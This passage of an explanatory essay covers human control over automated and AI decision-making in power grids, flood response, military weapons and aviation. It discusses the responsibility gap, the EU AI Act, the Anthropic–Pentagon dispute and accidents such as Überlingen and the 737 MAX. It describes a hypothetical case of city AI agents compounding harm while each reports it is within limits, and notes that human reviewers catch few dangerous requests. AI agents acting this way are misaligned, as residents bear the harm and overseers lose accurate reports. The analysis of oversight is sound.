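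In a slower exchange called MARI, each operator still decides manually whether to request reserves, though software chooses among the offers. Providers have 12.5 minutes to deliver these reserves in full, compared with five minutes in PICASSO. PICASSO repeats its calculation 30 times in two minutes, which is too fast for manual decisions.

### When a standing agreement can replace case-by-case decisions

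People decided about PICASSO's transfers once, when they agreed on the rules. A standing agreement can replace case-by-case human decisions if its parties include everyone whose permission the action needs, or someone entitled to act for them. The parties also have to describe the acceptable effects in terms a monitor can measure, such as megawatts across a border. Each party needs a way to tighten the limits before harm occurs, and the agreement has to settle who pays when one side gains at the other's expense.

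SAPEA similarly recommends that authorities set the thresholds for action and the rules for setting priorities before a crisis, whatever tools they use. An AI system can then apply those rules, but it should not redefine them.

Electricity suits such agreements unusually well because a megawatt from Germany does the same job as one from Austria, and the platform can change its selection four seconds later. Flood control suits them less well because homes are not interchangeable, and money may not make up for losing one. Two districts could still agree in advance on water releases small enough to flood nobody, and leave larger ones for officials to decide together.

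An agreement can also become outdated. If a town builds homes beside the river, a flow that was harmless when the districts signed may now reach those homes. The agreement should have an end date, and either side should be able to suspend it when conditions change.

Even a current agreement between organisations can leave out the people who bear the consequences. Electricity customers do not negotiate PICASSO's terms, but public regulators oversee those terms. When several city agencies run AI systems that affect each other, residents may have no comparable body overseeing the agencies' agreements.

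### AI agents in different city agencies

*Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, May 2026) examines a hypothetical case in Dubai in which three authorities run AI agents along the same main road. One manages electricity, another controls traffic signals, and the third detects driving offences with police cameras.

On a very hot afternoon, a metro closure sends about 15,000 extra commuters onto the road, and a cable fault develops at a substation. The electricity agent cuts power to equipment it classes as low-priority, including the controllers for some traffic signals. The traffic agent, which has no information about the power cut, lengthens the green lights on the main road, and this pushes queues into residential streets. The cameras then record a surge of minor offences by drivers caught in the congestion, and some drivers receive fines.

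The agents also make each other's problems worse. Traffic that moves to new streets may depend on signals whose power the electricity agent is about to cut. After 90 minutes, each system still reports that it is working within its limits, and the staff in each control room can see only part of the problem. The agencies' joint committee meets every three months, so it cannot intervene in time.

A driver can challenge the fine, but no single authority can explain how the three systems produced the situation that led to it. Butt and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act does not close this gap. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but not when the AI is a safety component in managing road traffic, electricity, water, gas or heating. These systems are also exempt from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that public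 bodies must carry out for other high-risk AI.

Other legal duties still apply, including risk management and human oversight. Under EU data-protection law, the driver might be able to demand that a person review a fully automated fine. But the police could not use that review to make the electricity company disclose why it cut the power. Extending the AI Act's right to an explanation to all three systems would not fully solve the problem, because each explanation would cover only one system.

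The case is a thought experiment, not evidence of how often such failures happen. Butt and colleagues found no public source showing that Dubai's electricity company treats power to traffic signals as something that can wait. The EU's Act would not normally apply to systems used in Dubai, and it is unclear whether software that merely improves signal timing counts as a safety component. But the physical link between the power supply and traffic is real. The power cut that stopped Waymo's taxis in San Francisco in December 2025 also darkened traffic signals, and the stalled cars blocked routes that emergency vehicles needed. Unlike those cars, the agents in the Dubai case keep adapting to each other's effects.

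Butt and colleagues propose 25 measures, including a record of which systems affect each other, joint oversight during incidents and a way for residents to contest decisions that involve several agencies. They estimate that joint monitoring would identify the problem in about 30 minutes. Nobody has tested the measures, and they acknowledge that something simpler might be enough. For example, the electricity company could agree never to cut power to traffic signals without clearance from the traffic control room. This rule would cover a connection the agencies already know about, but they would still need joint monitoring to find connections they don't know about.

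### How far emergency services have gone

Emergency services mainly use AI to inform people's decisions. SAPEA found AI effective for environmental monitoring, early warning and assessing damage from satellite images. Agents that produce whole maps remain largely untested in live emergencies. SAPEA considers AI poorly suited to unfamiliar situations and moral trade-offs, and found no evidence yet on how much human control different uses in crisis management require. It also found that organisations trialling or using AI tools did not consistently include human approval or test it under stress.

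Poor information is a more basic obstacle. In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) reported to the US Department of Homeland Security that emergency managers lack consistent, timely information from other organisations, and that much of their own exists only on paper or in conversation. The report presents AI agents as a future way to combine these records. Until the records are combined, an agent that assigns rescue crews across three counties might lack information on which crews are available.

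Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, describes a prototype that turns warnings into personal advice, such as which shelter to use. It limits how many people a message can reach and refers advice that breaks local rules to a city official. Lim tested it in simulations, with 52 users, and in a city pilot, where it reduced duplicate volunteer assignments by 26%. City staff asked who would be responsible for wrong advice. The system records the data and model version behind each recommendation, which helps investigators trace an error but does not settle who had authority to send the message.

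In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) report that their system was 39% more accurate than people with experience of disasters at classifying social media posts and images from past events, for example by how severe the damage was. This result supports using AI to help assess damage, but it provides little evidence about letting AI give orders or about coordinating agencies that disagree.

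### A river flood in Texas

In a flood, some of these decisions have to be quick. On 16 July 2026, the Guadalupe River near Comfort, Texas, rose from about 1.7 metres to 11.3 metres in just over three hours, according to official readings in WNYC's *Flood sirens blare in South Central Texas as rivers reach perilous heights*. At that average rate of 5 centimetres a minute, the river would rise about half a metre while an operator spent ten minutes confirming an alert.

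Texas law limits who can order an evacuation. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3111*, a mayor or a county judge, who presides over the county's governing body, may order one and control entry to a disaster area, but only in places under their own authority. They can also authorise reasonable force to remove people who stay, according to LegalFix's *Section 418.185. Mandatory Evacuation* (2019).

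If a mayor and a county judge disagree, the judge's decision prevails, according to County Progress. The Texas Attorney General says a declaration of local disaster gives the judge these additional powers. The declaration lapses after seven days unless the governing body agrees to extend it, so the officials' emergency powers are temporary.

The table is a hypothetical example in which a Texas county runs the AI and owns both a small drainage gate and a dam whose water flows into the next county.

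| Action | Mode | Envelope | Legal authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read river gauges | Bounded | Listed gauges only, with an alert when they disagree | The owner of each gauge | Reading changes nothing, and nearby gauges can reveal a faulty one |
| Fly survey drones | Bounded | Inside the county, below a set height, and landing when a rescue helicopter approaches | The county's drone operator, under federal aviation rules | Early pictures help rescuers, and the limits reduce the risk of a collision |
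| Move a small gate | Bounded | Ten centimetres at a time, while the water stays in the county's channel | The county, as owner | The county can reverse the movement, and the effects stay inside its territory |
| Close a road | Bounded where a road crosses a stream bed; approval elsewhere | Two sensors detect water on the road; only a person may reopen it | County judge or mayor, for entry to a disaster area | Delay could drown a driver, but closing other roads could block an escape route |
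| Send a public alert | Bounded for sirens; approval for detailed instructions | Mapped flood zones, once the river passes a set height | For sirens, the city inside its limits and the county elsewhere | A siren gains time, but wrong instructions could send people towards the water |
| Order an evacuation | Reserved; the system may advise | None | County judge or mayor, within their own area | The order can lead to the use of force, and travelling during a flood is dangerous |
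| Release water towards the next county | Bounded up to an agreed flow; reserved above it | The flow that both counties accept, checked against gauges downstream | The county operates the dam; the next county's officials act for its residents | A larger release could flood people over whom the county has no authority |
| Request outside help | Approval | The system drafts the request but cannot send it | County judge or mayor asks; the other organisation decides | The request could draw crews away from people who need them elsewhere |

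Some sirens already use water sensors to sound automatically, much like the ones in the table. During the July 2026 flood, six sirens near Ingram went off after detecting high water, and people left a campground and nearby homes, according to the private company that installed them. The company notified the county's dispatchers soon after the sirens went off. Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026) also reports that one flood siren did not sound immediately. A siren only warns people, so it doesn't take over the judge's power to order them out. Still, dispatchers should receive the alert at the same time as residents, because they may need to send crews to help people leave.

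Either a creek sensor or a person can set off the siren in Comfort, Texas, Euronews (2025) reports. The town prefers to sound it manually, according to *Texas Town Spared by Deadly Floods Had One Lifesaving Advantage*. In the flood of July 2025, the county ordered people near the river to leave at about 8 a.m., roughly an hour before the water began to rise there. The fire department sounded the sirens at 10:52, seven minutes after the river peaked, according to KSAT's *Comfort's decision to install sirens credited with saving lives* (2025). The sirens received much of the credit for saving lives, but these times suggest that the evacuation order and earlier phone alerts also mattered a great deal. People ordered the evacuation well before the river rose, but an automatic trigger might have sounded the sirens sooner.

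Road closures still depend heavily on crews. KERA News' *Heavy rain keeps Texas Hill Country under flood warnings* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Comfort's volunteer firefighters monitored flood sensors but also checked crossings and closed roads themselves. According to the Texas Water Development Board's *Senate Bill 3 Implementation*, current guidance favours automated gates, among other measures, for these crossings because drivers can understand a barrier more easily than a siren.

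Releasing water is the hardest action in the table to automate. The two counties could limit the dam's release, *R*, with the rule

*R* ≤ *C* − *T* − *M*

where *C* is the flow that the river downstream can carry without flooding anyone, *T* is the flow from other streams, and *M* is a safety margin. Suppose *C* is 300 cubic metres per second and *M* is 30. If the other streams bring 100, the system may release up to 170. If heavy rain raises their flow to 220, it may release only 50.

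The water may take three hours to reach the next county, so *T* has to be a forecast of the flow when the water arrives. Nobody can bring the water back if the forecast is wrong. The next county should supply its own gauge readings and be able to lower the limit directly.

If the reservoir keeps rising and the county needs to release 120 when the limit is 50, the system has to stop at 50 and alert officials in both counties. A good forecast could show them which streets would flood, but they would still have to decide whether to flood them, and the next county's judge would need time to order people out. Holding the water back could also be dangerous if the dam is close to overflowing. The counties therefore need to agree beforehand who may decide if one county's officials can't be reached.

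## Responsibility and the decisions that law keeps for people

If county officials flood a street to save a dam, the residents can demand an explanation, sue the county or vote the officials out. They can't do any of this to an AI system, which is an argument for leaving the most serious decisions to people even when a system would decide just as well.

### The responsibility gap

When someone suffers a grave and avoidable harm, a person should have to answer for it by explaining the decision and accepting blame if it was wrong. But it is fair to blame people only if they could have known what might happen and had enough control to prevent it. When a learning system acts alone, there may be nobody who had both that knowledge and that control.

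Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for design faults and the operator for misuse. A learning system forms its own rules from data and may keep changing them after delivery, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic and that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

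Suppose the AI system on the gas main has learned from old records that a pattern of small pressure changes comes before a rupture. It detects the pattern and closes a valve on an intact pipe, which cuts off a hospital's heating. The developer knew how the system learned, but not what it had learned from this company's records. The operator could have stopped the valve from closing but had no warning. The managers knew only that the system was usually right.

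In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and the commanding officer did not control its choice. Punishing the weapon would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

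The gap concerns blame more than compensation. The law can make a company pay for damage even if nobody was at fault, as it does in many countries for defective products. Such a payment might be enough for a hospital that lost its heating for a night, but it would not satisfy Sparrow.

People may also feel less responsible when a machine makes the decision. Zampaglione and Fukai Sanchez Miguel Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call this effect a "moral buffer".

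In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army platoon leader, describes answering for a mistake made during a battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

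Human judgement did not prevent this mistake, and Ramos accepts that an AI system comparing the reports might have. But the army had someone who could explain what the platoon knew and why it fired. Ramos would keep people in charge of lethal decisions in close combat on the ground, where fighters hide among civilians, but thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

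### Meaningful human control

The main answer to the responsibility gap is to keep systems under meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
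- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that they are morally responsible for its effects.

The gas company wants to close a valve when a pipe ruptures, but not to cut off a hospital without warning. A system that reacts only to pressure fails the tracking condition, because it would close the valve whether or not a hospital depended on it. The company could give the system data on the hospital's supply and require the operator's approval before the valve closes, or take that valve off the permitted list.

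The tracing condition fails if the engineer who set the limits has left and nobody told the operator that the system can misclassify a power station's demand as a rupture. A manager who has studied the test results and signed the limits could satisfy the condition, even if asleep when the valve closes, but an operator who approves every closure without understanding the system could not.

Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with bounded mode, and a person's approval does not guarantee such control. The definition is harder to use as a test, because it doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, or whose reasons count when the gas company and the hospital disagree.

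### Blame without control

A company can appear to close the gap by naming a supervisor who has little real control. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

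One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when a relief valve received the command to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open and cooling water was escaping. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the control panel had misled them.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 raises the same problem, though the supervisor was also at fault. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

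Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems seem legitimate. He also argued that they let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the staff who use the systems.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. Under this approach, the gas company would not rely on its operators' approval until it had measured how many planted errors they catch. Operators elsewhere have done poorly on such tests, which supports Green's concern, but the results do not show that oversight must fail when supervisors have enough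 time and independent evidence.

### Answering for the limits

Another objection is that responsibility can rest with whoever set the system's limits. If the head of operations put the hospital's valve on the permitted list without checking what it supplied, that decision was negligent, even though the system chose when to close the valve.

Sparrow's argument still applies when the limits were reasonable and the system did something nobody could have foreseen, because it would then be unfair to blame the person who set the limits. One reply is that some harms are accidents, and a careful gas company may not be to blame for every burst pipe either. But a company could use this reply as an excuse if it deployed a system without trying to find out how it might fail.

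Narrow limits make unpredictability a weaker excuse, because the head of operations can work out the worst result without predicting each decision. Someone who signs knowing that the worst result is 1,200 homes without gas both understands the risk and has control over it. This approach works best when the worst result is tolerable. If the limits still allow a weapon to kill people who are surrendering, the officer who signs would have to accept that risk in advance, and many people think no one should.

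### What the rules require

Laws have long reserved some decisions, such as prescribing drugs, for licensed people, though Utah has shown that a state can waive such rules for AI. Newer rules on AI and weapons use similar phrases about human control but require different things.

| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight: people must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Law, but these duties do not apply yet |
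| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Weapons designed to allow human judgement, and official review of most new autonomous weapons | Internal policy of the US military |
| US and Chinese statement, 2024 | A human decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment without legal force |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Human judgement and control, but not approval of each attack | Agreed by an expert group; not a treaty |

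#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Except in one special case, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a gas company could comply by having an operator watch the system and stop it when necessary.

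Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias. A company could satisfy this requirement with a training course and still have supervisors who miss most errors. The word "effectively" in the article gives regulators a reason to ask for better evidence.

The EU has delayed these duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An AI safety component on a gas main would normally fall under the 2027 date. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

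#### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, set its policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it may select and attack targets by itself.

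Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military uses them, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. People therefore decide whether the military may have the weapon and where to send it, but the weapon may select its own targets.

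#### The statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest demand for a human decision among the four rules but also the least detailed, since the statement did not provide for inspections or define control. A president who launched missiles because of a false AI warning would still have made the decision, so the commitment does not protect the evidence a president relies on.

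#### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should secure this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission and be able to switch it off in time.

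Within these limits, a weapon could attack without further approval. The draft used "should" for these measures, which is weaker than "must". A November 2024 version had included a ban on using weapons without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. At the same meeting, Russia said each state should choose its own forms of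 control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A warship's use is much less likely to change than that of a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the time a weapon strikes it.

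In November 2026, the member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The expert group will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

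The December 2025 draft also stated that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but argued that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. A law that declares an officer responsible does not give that officer the knowledge or time to prevent a wrong attack.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

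The 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a supplier that wants a stricter limit has to put it in a contract. Anthropic's terms for the US military prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

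Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. A department memorandum also pointed to Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the memorandum cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic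 suggested this episode was a misunderstanding. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

The government's case is strongest on authority. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company. Anthropic's claim about reliability is about what the technology can do, and a developer may know more about that than its customer. Officials who have the right to decide can still need that knowledge to decide responsibly.

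The contract was also a weak safeguard. The California court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce the two limits or directly see how the department used Claude. The terms worked only if the department kept its promise, whereas a monitor can block forbidden commands.

After Anthropic refused to give way in February 2026, the department designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company from defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. On 27 August, one of them, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and set aside a designation made under one law.

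In the latest ruling, on 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law covers the risk of a supplier altering a product so that it fails, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. They also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms.

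According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. The rulings concern procurement, fair procedure and free speech, so neither settles whether a person must approve an autonomous attack.

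### Requiring more than one person

Even a person with full knowledge and control may be mistaken, corrupt or under threat, so an organisation can require several people to agree to the gravest acts. Article 14 requires this in one special case, the remote identification of people by features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

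In a more familiar example, two US missile officers have to act together to launch nuclear missiles, which stops one officer from starting a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so the rule gives little protection against a bad presidential order.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that autonomous weapons could extend this weakness to ordinary forces. An order now passes through many officers and soldiers, who can question it or refuse if it is clearly unlawful. If obedient machines replace them, a hacker, a coup plotter or a faulty AI system might need only a few points of access to take control of much of the force. Torges suggests borrowing safeguards from nuclear command, including authenticated orders, limits on how much of the force one person or system can reach, and a requirement that more than one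 party agree to its use. Commanders have reason to accept the first two, which protect their control, but often resist the third because it constrains them.

Shared consent reduces wrong approvals but can also block justified acts. Suppose each person wrongly approves 10% of unjustified requests, and refuses or cannot be reached for 5% of justified ones. If their errors are independent, the results are:

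| Who must agree | Unjustified requests approved | Justified requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 1% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 0.7% |

In this example, requiring any two of three people is better than relying on one person in both respects, but it takes three trained people. The benefit shrinks if they all see the same false report, or if each assumes that another has checked it. Careless reviewers also add little. If each stopped only 13.6% of dangerous requests, like the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment, two independent reviewers would stop about 25%.

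Requiring several signatures can also bring back the responsibility gap, because each signer can say they relied on the others. The organisation can reduce this by making each signer responsible for a different question. For example, before the gas company reopens a main, the crew leader could confirm that every building is safe to reconnect, and the shift supervisor could confirm that the pipe is sound. Each would have to see the evidence for their own answer, and either could stop the reopening.

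## Emergencies in which human approval comes too late

In some emergencies, the harm happens before anyone could approve a response. This is the hardest objection to reserving grave actions for people. Engineers have trusted machines to act immediately for decades. Some of those machines have saved many lives and others have killed people, and comparing them shows when speed justifies acting without approval.

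### Cutting off customers to save a power grid

A European power grid runs at 50 hertz, or cycles a second. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Until something else responds, it falls each second by

*fx* / 2*H*

where *f* is the normal frequency, *x* is the share of generation lost, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could replace their full output. If *x* is 10% and *H* is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second. After four seconds it reaches 47.5 hertz, at which power stations may start to disconnect to protect themselves, and each one that does makes the fall steeper.

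In automatic load shedding, relays at substations disconnect customers because no operator could choose which ones to cut off in four seconds. Each relay measures the grid's frequency and disconnects a block of customers when the frequency drops below a set value. In continental Europe, the first blocks lose power at about 49 hertz, and others follow as the frequency approaches 48.

The frequency of Britain's grid fell to 48.8 hertz on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of output from a wind farm and a gas power station. Relays automatically cut off about 1.1 million customers. The rest of the grid kept running, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

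Relying on people can have much worse results. In the North American blackout of August 2003, about 50 million people lost power. The official US and Canadian inquiry concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before a critical line failed, could have kept the blackout from spreading. The local operators could have done this by hand, but their alarm software had failed and they did not know how serious the problem was.

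Load shedding protects only against the problem its relays measure. In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the relays worked but could not stop the grid from collapsing. Excessive voltage was making generators disconnect, and cutting off customers did not lower the voltage.

### Fighters that pull themselves up

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) relies on a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only at the last moment when it can still save the aircraft, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

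Earlier collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this was not enough because pilots lost trust in warnings after false alarms, sometimes misread them, and could not respond if they were unconscious or had lost their sense of which way was up.

The designers had to make the computer act early enough to save the aircraft but not so early that it interfered with a pilot flying low on purpose. Test pilots therefore flew towards terrain, pulled up at their own comfort limit, and rated their anxiety. The results showed how late the computer had to act for pilots not to find it a nuisance. The computer acts between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft can clear the ground. A competent, attentive pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system takes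 very little authority away from people who can still use it.

*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) lists the design's priorities as "do no harm" first, not impeding the pilot's mission second, and preventing collisions third. By 2009, the development programme had flown more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years.

*Auto GCAS*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who fainted during high-force manoeuvres and regained consciousness while the computer was pulling the aircraft up.

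Pilots can override the system or switch it off. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may instead trust it too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them.

### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, in which the computer decides and the pilots carry out its decision, the reverse of the usual roles in supervised mode. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew when that time falls below 48 seconds and tells them to climb or descend at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, without asking an air traffic controller first.

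On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw an alert and called Zurich three times but could not get through.

The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the last minute:

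| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller noticed the conflict and ordered the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew complied |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeated the order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent while the controller was busy with another aircraft |
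| 8 | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster, but it was still descending |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the instruction was to climb. A colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down.

Both crews were following the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to obey TCAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, blamed both the late and mistaken human instructions and the incomplete and contradictory rules about TCAS.

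The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Following TCAS in both aircraft would have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level instead, the descending Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The accident therefore does not show that a machine is always a better judge than a controller.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed, despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, following its own TCAS instruction. The 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people.

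In October 2002, the German investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to give TCAS instructions priority over controllers. ICAO did so in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The investigators also recommended transmitting the instructions to controllers, so that they would know when an aircraft was about to change course. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its instructions when one crew does not comply.

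### When fast systems killed

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March, and both crew members died. The Patriot system had classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft's identification signal had also probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

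On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself after the crew made the launchers ready. Nobody specifically approved this attack, whereas a person had approved the first. In both cases, the classification was wrong and the crew had little independent evidence.

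Real targets were also rare. The US Defense Science Board later compared about 41,000 coalition flights with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With those numbers, a system that mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile would produce about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real attacks.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a much simpler automatic function, called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. It acted when the wing flaps were up, the autopilot was off, and a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

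On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew used the switches that stopped MCAS, but these also disabled the electric control of the tail, and at high speed the crew could not turn the backup wheel by hand. The two crashes killed 346 people.

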